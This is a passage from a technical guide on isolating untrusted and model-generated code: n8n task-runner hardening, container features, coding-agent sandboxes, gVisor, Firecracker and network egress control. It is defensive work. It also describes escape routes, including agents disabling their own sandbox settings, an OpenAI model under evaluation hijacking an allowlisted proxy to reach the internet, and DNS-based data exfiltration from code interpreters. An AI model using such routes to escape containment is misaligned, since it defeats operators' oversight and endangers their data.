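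n8n deprecated internal mode from version 3.0, which has been in beta since 27 October 2026, according to Münch (2026), in *Preparing n8n for v3*. The server logs a warning when it starts in internal mode, and n8n plans to remove the mode in a later version. But internal mode is still the default, so an operator who changes nothing will get it.

Docker, a widely used container tool, may give n8n operators a false sense of security. n8n requires a Docker-based installation from version 3.0, but in internal mode the server and the runner are in the same container. That container helps protect the rest of the machine from n8n, but it doesn't protect n8n's credentials from the runner. GCVE's *Sandbox escape in n8n Python task runner allows for arbitrary code execution* (2026) adds to the confusion by giving n8n's official Docker image as an example of external mode.

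Operators who choose external mode should check that n8n is using it. In a forum post titled *Internal "JS Task Runner" spawns despite N8N_RUNNERS_MODE=external in v2.0.3*, a user reported that the server still started an internal runner, which took all the tasks while the external one sat idle. The report is unconfirmed, but the check is easy because n8n logs the name of each runner that registers.

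### What a container adds

A container is a group of processes that use the host's kernel but have a restricted view of the system. Linux has no single container feature, so Docker and similar tools build containers from several kernel features, each of which limits something different.

Namespaces limit which parts of the system are visible to a process. A process in its own mount namespace has its own directory tree, and one in its own process namespace can't list or signal processes outside it. If code escapes from n8n's runner into a sidecar, n8n's settings folder isn't in its directory tree, and n8n's process isn't under `/proc`. This is more reliable than a list of forbidden names, because no path available to the code leads to the file. The isolation fails if the operator makes the wrong thing visible. For example, some operators mount Docker's control socket in a container so that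 software inside can start other containers, but access to that socket effectively gives access to the whole host.

Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory and processor time a group of processes can use and how many processes it can start. Without such limits, code in a sidecar could use up the machine's memory and bring down n8n, despite the isolation between them.

Seccomp limits which system calls a process can make. For example, a filter can refuse calls that mount disks or load code into the kernel, which a script that splits addresses never needs. Blocking calls also leaves an attacker fewer parts of the kernel to search for bugs. But a filter can check only the call and its numerical arguments. It can't read a file's name, which is stored in the program's memory, so it can't allow access to one file and refuse it to another.

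AppArmor and SELinux, two sets of kernel rules that apply on top of ordinary file permissions, can make that distinction. A Linux system normally uses one or the other. AppArmor's rules refer to files by path, while SELinux attaches labels to files and processes and specifies which labels may interact. Either can deny a program access to a file even if the program's user ID would normally allow it.

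All of these features depend on the same kernel, so a single kernel bug may let an attacker bypass them all. Stopping a container from contacting other machines requires separate network rules.

### n8n's hardening list

n8n's *Harden task runners* recommends five measures. Each blocks a different step that an attacker might take after getting past the runner's own restrictions.

| Measure | Attack it blocks | What the attacker can still do |
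|---|---|---|
| Run the runner in a sidecar | Reading n8n's encryption key, files and environment variables | Interfere with other tasks on the runner |
| Use the "distroless" image, which has no shell or package manager | Running shell commands or installing tools | Write the same steps in JavaScript or Python |
| Run as `nobody`, an account without administrator rights | Acting as administrator in the container, or on the host after escaping from it | Use whatever that account can reach |
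| Make the file system read-only, except for a small temporary directory | Changing the runner's program or settings so that later tasks run the attacker's code | Leave files in the temporary directory |
| Add an AppArmor rule for two kinds of file under `/proc` | Reading other processes' environment variables and the list of mounted directories | Read any secret in the runner's own environment |

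A sidecar shouldn't contain n8n's secrets, but the launcher needs the shared token. n8n's runner image can't read secrets from a file, so the operator has to supply the token as an environment variable. Without the AppArmor rule, escaped code might read the token from the launcher's entry under `/proc`.

The distroless image is probably the weakest of the five, because the attacker can already use a full programming language. It still stops ready-made attacks that rely on a shell.

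n8n's list omits cgroups and seccomp. Docker applies a standard seccomp filter unless the operator turns it off. Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, normally leaves the filter to the operator. Neither limits a container's memory by default, so an operator should add both a seccomp filter and cgroup limits to n8n's list.

Operators can also weaken the runner through its settings. One setting turns off all of the runner's own security measures to support modules that need insecure JavaScript features, and another can let authors import any built-in module. In internal mode, an author then hardly needs an escape to reach the server's files. In external mode, the container still separates the author's code from n8n.

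### Tasks that share a runner

n8n describes the sidecar as "a fully isolated environment". That may be a fair description of the boundary between the runner and n8n, but the tasks inside the runner are not fully isolated from one another.

NVD's *CVE-2026-27495 Detail* describes a flaw that let a workflow author's JavaScript escape the runner's sandbox. n8n fixed it in the same releases as the Python flaw CVE-2026-27494, which had similar consequences. Even in external mode, the workflow author might access or interfere with other tasks on the same runner, so n8n recommended that mode only as a temporary measure to reduce the damage. The flaw's severity score of 9.4 doesn't distinguish between internal and external modes.

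By default, one runner accepts up to ten JavaScript tasks or five Python tasks at once, and those tasks can belong to different authors. Suppose an attacker's Code node runs alongside one that formats salary records. The runner doesn't hold n8n's encryption key, but it holds the salary records because the second node needs them as input. The attacker might copy the records or change a bank account number before the result goes back to n8n. If the number were changed, n8n would use its own valid credentials to send the altered payment.

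The attacker may not need to run code at the same time as the victim either. A runner shuts down only after 15 idle seconds, which may not happen all day on a busy server. Code that had taken over the runner's process might be able to wait there for somebody else's task.

### One runner for each task or tenant

Limiting a runner to one task at a time doesn't give each task its own runner. The same process still handles different authors' tasks in turn, so an attacker who alters it could affect later tasks. Separating the tasks requires starting a new process for each one, ideally in a new container with an empty temporary directory, and discarding it afterwards.

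Starting a new runner for each task takes time and memory. An older edition of n8n's *Task runners* estimated that starting a runner on demand takes a few hundred milliseconds. If it takes 300, a workflow with four Code nodes would finish 1.2 seconds later. That delay wouldn't matter in a nightly report, but it might annoy someone waiting for a response to a web form. Ten simultaneous tasks would also need ten runners, each with its own interpreter in memory, where one runner is now enough.

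n8n once had a similar option for whole workflows, which ran each execution in its own process. n8n's *v1.0 migration guide* deprecated it because it complicated the code "while offering marginal benefits", and noted that executions start much faster in the main process. That judgement makes sense if the aim is to survive crashes. It says little about hostile authors, against whom a new process helps only if it also has less authority.

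One runner per tenant uses fewer resources, because a tenant's own tasks can share a process. The simplest way to do this in n8n is to give each tenant a separate instance with its own database, encryption key and sidecar. This also separates the tenants' credentials, which separate runners alone would not do. The operator then has more servers to maintain, and each instance's runner image must match its n8n version.

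Even one sidecar can be a burden. In *PSA*, a forum post from March 2026, Kindlund complained that a change in version 2.8 had left users of external mode without a working runner for weeks. An operator in that position may be tempted to go back to internal mode, which would remove the boundary.

### Coding agents on a developer's computer

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. It normally runs under the developer's user ID, so its commands can read the developer's keys and change any of their files. OpenAI acknowledges this about its own coding agent, Codex. An ordinary container can be inconvenient because the agent's commands need the developer's project and many of the tools installed on the computer.

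Agents can instead apply similar controls to individual commands. On Linux, many use bubblewrap, a small program that starts a command in new namespaces without administrator rights. Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, lets a program permanently give up access to parts of the file system before it runs something else. macOS includes Seatbelt, which applies a list of rules to a process.

*Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) explains how Codex enforces one policy with different tools on Linux and macOS. On Linux, bubblewrap presents the whole file system as read-only, then makes the project directory writable. On macOS, Codex writes Seatbelt rules that refuse everything by default, then allow reading anywhere and writing in the project. In both cases, the kernel enforces these limits, so they hold however the model phrases a command and also cover any program the command starts.

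Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, has a sandbox for shell commands that works on Linux and macOS. It is off by default. Once a user turns it on, Anthropic gives these defaults:

- **Reading:** commands can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain credentials.
- **Writing:** commands can write to the project directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added.
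- **Network:** commands can't contact any outside address at first. When a command tries to reach a new one, Claude Code normally asks the user. In one mode, a separate model decides instead.

The reading rule is surprisingly broad. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* lists the directory that usually holds a developer's SSH keys and a file of Amazon cloud credentials among the things commands can read. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so the user has to name them. The broad rule is convenient because compilers and other tools read files from all over the disk, but it means the network limit has to stop a stolen key from leaving the computer. By default, Codex can also read almost anywhere but has no network access.

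The sandbox also covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it, as do the user's hooks, which are scripts that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points. Claude Code checks permission rules before it uses those tools, but the kernel doesn't enforce the rules. A user who wants one boundary around everything can run the whole agent in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program, which blocks network access by default, according to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*.

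Two other defaults can let commands run without a sandbox. If a required program such as bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless the user has configured it to stop instead. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can retry it outside. In the ordinary mode, the retry needs the user's approval unless an existing rule already allows the command. An organisation that relies on the sandbox should change both defaults.

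### Settings that the sandboxed program can change

A sandboxed program must not be able to change the sandbox's settings, or it could loosen its own restrictions. A flaw disclosed in September 2026 let sandboxed agents in DeepSeek Harness, an open-source tool for running coding agents, change the setting that controlled their own sandbox, according to The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026).

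The rule is hard to follow because coding agents often keep their settings in the project directory, where their commands need to write. Claude Code therefore blocks writes to its own settings files even inside writable directories, and users can't exempt any of them. Codex also protects its settings directory within the project.

Other files need the same protection if a program outside the sandbox will later run them. A command could add a line to a shell's start-up file, for example, and the line would run with the developer's full access the next time they opened a terminal. Claude Code blocks writes to such start-up files in the project directory, and to the scripts that Git runs automatically. But it can't protect every such file. Docker, for example, doesn't work inside the sandbox, so some users let Docker commands run outside it. The agent could then edit the project's Docker configuration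 from inside the sandbox and have Docker carry it out with the user's own access.

A developer who downloads a project also gets its settings files, which whoever wrote the project could have used to weaken the sandbox. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could turn the unsandboxed retry back on after the user had turned it off in their personal settings. Now the user's choice to turn it off takes precedence.

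n8n's hardening list includes a read-only file system, which applies the same rule to the task runner. The launcher's configuration file, stored inside the sidecar, sets which modules authors may import and which environment variables the runner receives. If escaped code could rewrite that file, the next runner might start with fewer restrictions.

### Runners for the example firm

If the example firm uses n8n, it should switch to external mode now rather than wait for n8n to remove internal mode. It should apply all five hardening measures, limit memory and the number of processes, and check in the log which runners register. An attacker who steals an author's password and escapes from a Code node would then be in a container without the encryption key, and could no longer decrypt the payroll credential from there.

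The attacker could still interfere with other authors' tasks on the same runner, including any that handle salaries. Starting a new runner for every task would be difficult in n8n, so the firm would do better to move the payroll workflows to a second instance with its own sidecar and give accounts there only to the few people who maintain those workflows. The firm would then have two servers to upgrade, but other authors' code would not run alongside payroll data, and the main instance would no longer need the payroll credential.

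The support agent can have a stricter arrangement, because each of its scripts is short and needs very little. The program that runs the agent could start a new container for each script, with its own account, a read-only file system, no network access and a copy of the two invoices to compare. It would delete the container once it had the output. The customer is already waiting for the model to write the script, so a few hundred milliseconds more would hardly matter. If a customer got hostile code into the script, the code could read only those invoices, unless it could also exploit the kernel that the container shares with the rest of the machine.

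## Separate kernels: gVisor and microVMs

Containers share the host's kernel, so code in a container that exploits a kernel bug can gain administrator rights, leave its namespaces and read any process's memory. Podala Narasimha therefore wants model-generated code to have stronger isolation than an ordinary container provides. On the example firm's server, an attacker who escaped from the n8n sidecar this way could read the encryption key from the n8n process.

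A stricter seccomp filter helps, but it can block only the system calls that the program doesn't need. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites 15 different system calls for a trivial Linux program and 224 for a typical Ubuntu installation. A platform that lets people run any program has to allow most of these, which leaves much of the kernel open to attack. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that the most capable language models could exploit containers the researchers had deliberately weakened.

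The alternative is to give the untrusted code its own kernel. gVisor, an open-source project from Google, does this with a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that handles system calls in place of the host kernel. Firecracker, developed by Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs the code in a microVM, a minimal virtual machine with its own guest kernel.

### Opening a file in a container

Suppose the support agent's Python script opens a file containing two invoices. In an ordinary container, Python makes a system call, which the seccomp filter allows because almost every program opens files. The host kernel then looks up the file's name in the container's directory tree, checks the permissions and finds the file on the disk.

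The host kernel does all of this work, so an attacker only has to defeat the kernel. A bug in any code that the permitted system calls can reach may be enough.

### Opening it through gVisor

With gVisor, the script makes the same system call, but different code answers it:

1. The part of gVisor called the Platform intercepts the call and redirects it to the Sentry.
2. The Sentry is a process that does a kernel's work for the script. According to gVisor, this includes system calls, memory management and threads.
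3. If the file is on the host, the Sentry needs help to open it. In the version that Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, studied, it asked a separate process called the Gofer.
4. The Gofer opens the file with its own system call to the host kernel.
5. The Sentry gives the script a number that stands for the open file.

The host kernel still does some of the work, but gVisor (2021) never passes an application's system call straight through to it. An attacker must first exploit a bug in the Sentry to take over that process. gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) notes that a restricted set of seccomp filters still applies to a compromised sandbox. These filters can be much stricter than a container's because they only have to permit the calls that gVisor itself makes. To reach the rest of the machine, the attacker then needs a second bug, in the part of the host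 kernel that those few calls can reach. A bug in the Gofer might give a shorter route to the host's files.

### Opening it in a Firecracker microVM

A virtual machine relies on processor features that let a guest kernel run almost as if it had the hardware to itself. On Linux, a part of the host kernel called KVM controls these features. A separate program, the virtual machine monitor, provides the guest's virtual disk and network card. Firecracker is one such monitor, and each microVM has its own Firecracker process.

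1. The script makes its system call, and the guest kernel answers it.
2. The guest kernel looks up the file name in its own file system, which is on the virtual disk. If it already has the data in memory, it needs nothing from the host.
3. Otherwise, it asks the virtual disk for certain numbered blocks.
4. KVM passes the request to the Firecracker process.
5. Firecracker reads the blocks from a file on the host that holds the whole virtual disk, and puts them in the guest's memory.

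The host kernel never handles the name of the invoice file. Agache and colleagues decided against letting the guest use the host's file system directly because file systems are large and complex, and sharing one would have exposed much more of the host kernel to attack.

Firecracker's design assumes that the guest kernel is hostile, so an attacker who takes it over has gained little. The attacker must still get through either Firecracker or KVM. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, including about 1,400 for the virtual disk. QEMU, an older monitor that can imitate many more devices, has over 1.4 million.

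An attacker who takes over the Firecracker process is still inside a second sandbox. A companion program called the jailer starts Firecracker without administrator rights, in its own directory tree and namespaces, with a seccomp filter that permits 24 system calls. To escape this sandbox, the attacker also needs a bug in the host kernel. A bug in KVM, which has about 120,000 lines of code, is more dangerous because KVM is part of the host kernel, so the jailer may not help.

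gVisor and Firecracker both still depend on the host kernel, but they let untrusted code reach much less of it. Agache and colleagues cite research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code, and in their experience a virtual machine monitor mostly uses that code. An attacker confined to it therefore has far fewer bugs to exploit.

### Where 125 milliseconds and 5 MiB come from

A Firecracker microVM is often said to start in 125 milliseconds and add 5 MiB of memory. Agache and colleagues claim less than 125 milliseconds and less than 5 MB in their introduction. AWS gives the same start-up time for i3.metal servers and the default microVM size. According to LWN, Firecracker's developers enforce its specifications with automatic tests, so 125 milliseconds is best understood as an upper limit they try to stay under on known hardware.

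The measurements in the paper are close to that limit but not always under it. Agache and colleagues used Firecracker 0.20.0 on an m5d.metal server with 48 processor cores and 384 GB of memory. When they started 50 microVMs at a time, 99% were ready within 146 milliseconds, and when they started 100 at a time, 99% were ready within 153 milliseconds. They summarize the startup time as "as little as 150ms" with a kernel and system software like those used in production.

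Those measurements also leave out some of the wait. They ran from when an already configured Firecracker process received the command to start the machine to when the guest kernel launched its first program, which is before Python loads. Adding a network interface took about 20 milliseconds more, and replacing the minimal guest kernel with the one that comes with Ubuntu 18.04 added about 900 milliseconds. An operator who uses a standard kernel may therefore wait more than a second for a microVM to start, rather than the expected 125 milliseconds.

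The memory figure is more reliable. Agache and colleagues measured about 3 MB per microVM, whatever its size, compared with about 131 MB for QEMU. But this is only the memory that Firecracker itself uses. The guest kernel also uses some of the memory assigned to the microVM, whereas a container has no kernel of its own. The host doesn't have to reserve all the assigned memory, because most microVMs use only part of their share. AWS had assigned its microVMs as much as ten times the memory and processor time that a server had.

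### How much slower the code runs

The table gives the measured overhead of both designs. The Firecracker figures come from Agache and colleagues' tests on an m5d.metal server, published in February 2020. The gVisor figure, from December 2021, is for its use at Ant, a Chinese financial technology company.

| Work | With the separate kernel | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Small disk reads in Firecracker, many at once | About 13,000 per second | Over 340,000 per second |
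| One small disk read at a time in Firecracker | 49 microseconds longer | – |
| Receiving data over one network connection in Firecracker | 15.6 Gb/s | 44.1 Gb/s |
| Overhead of one system call in gVisor | About 800 nanoseconds | About 70 nanoseconds |

Intercepting a system call in gVisor takes about 730 nanoseconds. This adds about 7 milliseconds to a script that makes 10,000 calls and about 0.7 seconds to one that makes a million. After interception, calls that the Sentry can handle alone take roughly as long as they would on Linux, but reading or writing a file also involves the host kernel and takes longer.

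A script that mostly calculates makes few system calls, so gVisor should hardly slow it down. Agache and colleagues also describe Firecracker's effect on processor speed as negligible. Comparing two invoices is mostly calculation once Python has loaded, but loading Python and its libraries means opening many files.

Firecracker's disk access was slow because it handled requests one at a time, which its developers expected to change. They also warned that its write results looked better than they should, because it didn't wait until the data was safely on the disk. gVisor's figure predates Systrap, its faster method of intercepting system calls, released in April 2023. gVisor's *Performance Guide* separates overhead that follows from the design, such as interception, from overhead that better code could remove, such as that of its less efficient network software. These numbers are old and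 come from different machines, so anyone choosing between the two today would do better to measure their own workload.

gVisor's design suggests that it will suit small, brief jobs, because it has no virtual hardware to set up and doesn't need a fixed amount of memory. However, it adds more overhead to each system call, and some programs don't work with it. In a microVM, a real Linux kernel handles system calls. Agache and colleagues found no software that failed to run in a microVM, apart from programs that need specific hardware.

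### Kata Containers and Agent Sandbox

Firecracker runs virtual machines but doesn't download container images or decide which server should run them. Kubernetes does both, and Kata Containers lets it run each pod (a group of containers that belong together) in a lightweight virtual machine with its own guest kernel. The operator chooses Kata or gVisor through a Kubernetes setting called RuntimeClass, and can usually keep the same container image.

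Agent Sandbox is a Kubernetes project for agents that run untrusted code. Kubernetes normally manages pods as interchangeable copies, which is awkward when an agent needs to return to the same machine and find the files it wrote a minute ago. Agent Sandbox adds an object called a Sandbox, which represents a single environment with a stable identity and its own stored state. Podala Narasimha describes three extensions: templates, in which an administrator sets out what a sandbox should contain; pools of sandboxes that the administrator starts in advance; and claims, which a program makes when it needs a sandbox.

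Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* describes a common interface that works with several isolation technologies, including gVisor and Kata, and the operator chooses among them. The project doesn't provide the isolation itself, and the name "Sandbox" doesn't guarantee a separate kernel, so an operator should check which technology a template uses.

Fast starts make operators more willing to discard sandboxes. If one user's script leaves something behind, the next user's script may read or run it, so Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for each session. If every start takes several seconds, operators will be tempted to reuse old sandboxes instead.

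A pool of sandboxes started in advance hides the startup delay but uses memory. The average number of sandboxes it needs is the number requested per second multiplied by the seconds each takes to start. At 125 milliseconds each, a platform that needs eight new sandboxes a second needs a pool of one. If each took two seconds, it would need sixteen, which at 256 MB each could use 4 GB of memory while idle. AWS keeps a small pool even though Firecracker starts quickly, because customers are sometimes waiting for the result.

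### SideKernel, a microVM for coding agents

Agent Sandbox is for servers, but many coding agents run on a developer's own computer. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a microVM sandbox for Macs. When the developer types one command in a project's folder, SideKernel starts a microVM with a minimal Linux kernel and makes the folder available inside it. Claude Code then runs in the microVM instead of directly on the Mac.

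Prasakis treats the agent as an adversary with full administrator rights inside the sandbox, whether an attacker has misled it or it has made a mistake. The microVM should still protect the Mac and any files outside the shared folder. Network controls are supposed to keep data in the sandbox from leaving and stop the agent from attacking other machines. In the version Prasakis describes, the developer can block all outside traffic except to Anthropic's service, but can't allow other addresses individually.

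The paper's measurements are about convenience. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents. Only 26 of those 68 currently ran them in a separate environment, and 35 never had, including 21 who had never considered it. The respondents came mostly from Prasakis's professional network and university, and a third worked in security, so Prasakis expects the real share of sandbox users to be lower.

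Those who had tried a sandbox complained most about setting up their tools again, getting network connections to work and sharing files. Prasakis turned these complaints into 23 tests of whether a sandbox has built-in support for a task, such as pasting an image. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes, a free but closed-source product from Docker, each passed 19. Three other microVM sandboxes passed 12. The developer of SideKernel chose and ran the tests, and a pass doesn't mean a feature is easy to use. The tests don't measure how hard SideKernel is to escape, and it has had no formal security review. Prasakis reports no start-up times or memory use.

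Prasakis also leaves open whether a microVM is safer than the Seatbelt rules that Codex and Claude Code use on Macs. Under those rules, the agent still runs on the Mac's own kernel, but that kernel enforces the rules. Prasakis thinks the answer depends on the threat model and deserves a separate study.

The type of attack seems to matter more than the technology. If the agent has an exploit for the macOS kernel, a microVM should protect better than Seatbelt, because the agent's system calls go to a different kernel. If the agent only tries to read the developer's SSH keys, protection depends on which files it can see. SideKernel is better here because it shares one folder by default, while Codex and Claude Code let commands read almost the whole disk, but a user could also write Seatbelt rules that hide the keys. If the agent tries to damage the project it is working on, neither a microVM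 nor Seatbelt helps, since the agent needs to edit those files. Seatbelt also works with tools that need macOS, which a Linux microVM can't run.

### How a separate kernel can fail

The shared folder is SideKernel's most obvious weakness. Prasakis accepts that the agent can read, change or destroy anything in it. As with Claude Code's sandbox, the danger also extends beyond the folder. The developer may later run a script that the agent has altered, such as the build script, so the agent could do damage outside the microVM without escaping from it. Reviewing changes before running them helps, as does giving the agent a copy of the project.

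Other things an operator connects to the sandbox can have the same effect. Kubernetes normally gives each pod a token that lets its code make requests to the cluster. Podala Narasimha leaves this token out of the recommended sandbox settings, since a separate kernel can't stop code from using a valid credential it has been given.

The monitor can have bugs too. In April 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) disclosed a flaw in Firecracker that let an administrator inside a microVM write outside the memory meant for a virtual device. The attacker could crash the Firecracker process or, under further conditions such as a custom guest kernel, perhaps run code on the host. The flaw affected only users who had turned on an optional way of connecting devices. AWS said none of its own services was affected, and fixed the flaw in versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1.

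Three months earlier, AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) had described a flaw in the jailer that could overwrite files on the host through a symbolic link (a file that points to another file). Neither disclosure is a reason to prefer ordinary containers, but firms that run Firecracker themselves have to install the fixes, while AWS customers can leave that to AWS.

Sandboxes with separate kernels still share a processor, so attacks like Spectre remain possible. Agache and colleagues turned off the feature that runs two instruction streams on one processor core, and they recommend against merging identical memory across microVMs. These measures reduce performance, and they accept that an operator facing less danger may skip some of them. Firecracker does not protect against attacks that measure power use or temperature.

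### When the cost is worth paying

When AWS started Lambda, its service for running customers' functions, it used containers to separate functions belonging to the same customer and virtual machines to separate customers. A customer who broke out of a container would find only their own code. AWS later gave every function its own microVMs, partly because with containers it had to choose between security and compatibility, and partly because it was hard to fill fixed-size virtual machines efficiently. Lambda still reuses a microVM for repeated runs of the same function, for up to 12 hours.

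A platform whose tenants must not see each other's data should therefore give each tenant a separate kernel. For three long-standing tenants, the simplest way is probably to rent three ordinary virtual machines, which start more slowly than gVisor or Firecracker but need no new software. gVisor or Firecracker makes more sense when thousands of tenants each run code for a few seconds, because starting an ordinary virtual machine for each one would be slow and wasteful.

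On a single-tenant platform, whether to use a separate kernel depends on who writes the code and what else is on the machine. If honest colleagues write the code and the main worry is mistakes, a container with limits on memory and processor time is enough. A separate kernel is worthwhile when strangers can influence the code, or when the machine holds something valuable enough to justify the effort of finding a kernel exploit. gVisor's *Production guide* similarly recommends sandboxing for services that outsiders can reach and for critical workloads that handle sensitive information.

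The choice between gVisor and Firecracker may depend on the hardware. Firecracker needs the processor's virtualisation features, which aren't always available on a rented virtual server. AWS runs Firecracker for Lambda on whole physical servers. gVisor doesn't need these features, so a firm can often add it to its existing server.

### Which of the firm's code needs its own kernel

A separate kernel is easier to justify for the support agent, because anyone who writes to the firm can influence the agent's scripts. The firm could run each script in a new gVisor container. It wouldn't need a pool, since a firm of this size probably handles only a few such questions a minute. The agent's program should still copy only the two invoices into the container. If it shared the whole invoice folder, a hostile script could read every customer's invoices without attacking any kernel.

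The value of gVisor for the n8n task runner depends on where the payroll credential is. While the main instance still holds it, running the sidecar under gVisor would be an easy improvement, because an attacker who escaped from a Code node could no longer use an ordinary kernel exploit to reach the n8n process. The firm should first test its workflows, as some packages may not work under gVisor and code that opens many files may run more slowly. All the tasks would still share one runner, so gVisor wouldn't stop one author's code from interfering with another's.

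Once the firm has moved payroll to a second instance, it should put that instance on its own virtual machine. The two instances would then have separate kernels, so a kernel exploit on the main one wouldn't expose the payroll credential. The firm doesn't need Firecracker because it has only two instances to separate.

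## Network access and credentials inside the sandbox

A separate kernel keeps hostile code away from the rest of the machine, but the code can still misuse whatever the operator puts inside the sandbox. Suppose the example firm's support agent runs its script in a microVM with two invoices, a password for the invoice database and an ordinary internet connection. If a customer gets hostile code into the script, that code could copy the whole database to the customer's own server without escaping the microVM. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, adds that such code could scan internal networks or attack other organisations. Tuttle writes for Vercel, a cloud company that sells sandboxes with network controls.

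Lampson (1973) described this difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, which defines confinement as running a program so that it can't pass information to any other program except its caller. The caller must be an exception because it needs the result, but hostile code can hide data in that result. If the support agent forwards the script's output to a customer who wrote the hostile code, that customer could read stolen data in the reply. Network rules can't prevent this, so the script should receive only data that this customer is allowed to see.

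Egress control, the rules on which outside addresses the code may contact, deals with the other ways out.

### No network, except for name lookups

The strictest rule is to allow no outside connections. This works only if it also covers the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as `example.com` into numerical addresses. When a program looks up a name, a resolver may forward the query to the server responsible for that domain. Anyone who owns a domain can run that server and see the names it receives. Untrusted code can therefore send stolen data to a domain's owner by putting the data in a name and looking it up, even if the sandbox never connects to the owner's server directly. The server's replies can also carry instructions back to the code.

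A DNS name can have at most about 250 characters, so a password fits into one lookup, while a 10 MB file would need tens of thousands. An operator who watches for unusual numbers of lookups might notice the file but would probably miss the password.

Researchers found this gap in two hosted code interpreters, which run a model's code on the provider's machines. One is part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for building agents. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) describes how the security company BeyondTrust used DNS to control code in the interpreter's "sandbox" mode, which was supposed to have no network access. The code could also read cloud storage if the operator had given the interpreter permission. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, one default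 set of permissions let it read every storage bucket in the customer's account and gave it full access to the stored secrets.

BeyondTrust reported this in September 2025. AWS decided that the interpreter was working as intended and changed its documentation to mention the lookups. For complete isolation, AWS recommends running the interpreter in a private network that the customer controls, with a DNS firewall.

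In the other interpreter, ChatGPT's, a single malicious prompt could make a conversation leak the user's messages and uploaded files, according to Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026). This path also used DNS (The Hacker News, 2026). OpenAI treated it as a flaw and fixed it on 20 February 2026, and there is no evidence that attackers used it.

Docker Sandboxes, the product Prasakis compared with SideKernel, had a similar gap. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) explains that the product's list of permitted destinations applied to web traffic but not to DNS, so code could look up any domain name. Since vendors mean different things by "no network", an operator should try a DNS lookup from inside the sandbox before relying on the label.

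### Filtering by address or name

Many jobs need some access to the network. An agent may have to download a package or query a database, for example.

An address allowlist permits connections only to specific IP addresses. The firewall checks only the destination, so the list works with any protocol. It suits a database server with a fixed address. Web services are harder to allowlist because their addresses change and many unrelated sites can share one. An allowlist also can't block harmful requests to an address while permitting harmless ones.

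Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* describes two ways to misconfigure a list of permitted destinations. If an operator permits some addresses but no domain names, Vercel leaves DNS lookups unrestricted, so code that may contact only a private database can still leak data through lookups. If the operator permits both addresses and domain names, the code can reach everything in the permitted address ranges, because the domain rules don't narrow them. A list of domains therefore gives no protection if the operator also permits all addresses.

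A domain filter checks the name of the server that the code tries to reach. Most web traffic is encrypted with TLS, but the program usually sends the server's name unencrypted at the start so that the server knows which site it wants. The firewall compares this name with the permitted ones and, if it matches, forwards the rest of the connection without decrypting it, so it can't see which page the code requests or what it uploads.

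The encrypted part of the request repeats the site's name, and hostile code can put a different name there. If both sites use the same servers, the request may reach the site the operator didn't permit. This is called domain fronting. Many providers reject requests whose names don't match, but Vercel's filter doesn't require a match by default. Vercel advises operators to permit narrow, single-purpose names whose servers host nothing else.

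### Reading the request

An inspecting proxy decrypts the traffic, checks it, and encrypts it again before sending it on. This only works if software in the sandbox accepts the proxy's certificates, the digital documents that servers use to prove their identity. Vercel therefore creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and makes the sandbox trust it.

The proxy can then distinguish between requests to the same site, so an operator might let the code submit a result to one path and refuse everything else. In Vercel's firewall, this takes a second rule that rejects the remaining requests, because a rule that applies special treatment only to certain requests lets the others through unchanged, which an operator could easily overlook.

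Vercel can also forward requests to a proxy that the operator runs. That proxy can examine the contents, remove sensitive fields and keep a record. But stolen data is hard to detect if the code has encrypted it or disguised it as an ordinary result. The proxy also has access to everything that passes through it, so it needs at least as much protection as the data.

### Permitted services that pass data on

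If the operator allows access to a site that accepts uploads, hostile code can send data there. Pearl (2026), in *Thinking Outside The Box*, got data out of a sandbox that NVIDIA had designed for agents. According to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks*, the attacks used GitHub, npm and other approved tools and did not exploit a conventional software flaw. Blocking GitHub would have stopped one of these routes, but coding agents often need it.

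A permitted service can also have flaws. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model under evaluation in July 2026 took over the package proxy on its sandbox's allowlist and used the proxy's connection to reach the internet.

Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that in October the security start-up AIR showed how code in Vercel Sandbox could send data out through an approved server without anyone taking over that server. The code could send the approved server a specially made certificate. When the server processed the certificate, it contacted another server of the attacker's choice and delivered the data. The sandbox's firewall did not block this because the sandbox had contacted only an approved destination.

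According to AIR's co-founder, Vercel said it needed time to find a patch and it was not yet clear how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR found no evidence that attackers had used the flaw but could not rule it out. Until there is a fix, an operator with sensitive data in such a sandbox could block all network access while untrusted code runs.

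Many jobs would still work with that restriction, because they need the network only at the start. Vercel lets operators change the network rules while the sandbox is running, so a trusted program can download the packages and data first, and the operator can close the network before the untrusted code starts.

### How secrets reach the code

Code in a sandbox often has to prove its identity to another service. Operators commonly supply a secret as an environment variable or in a file. Any code that can read either can use the secret. Tuttle points out that hostile code can also copy the secret elsewhere, so an attacker can keep using it after the sandbox stops. A file has the advantage that the operator can restrict it to one user ID, but the code that needs the secret must still be able to read it.

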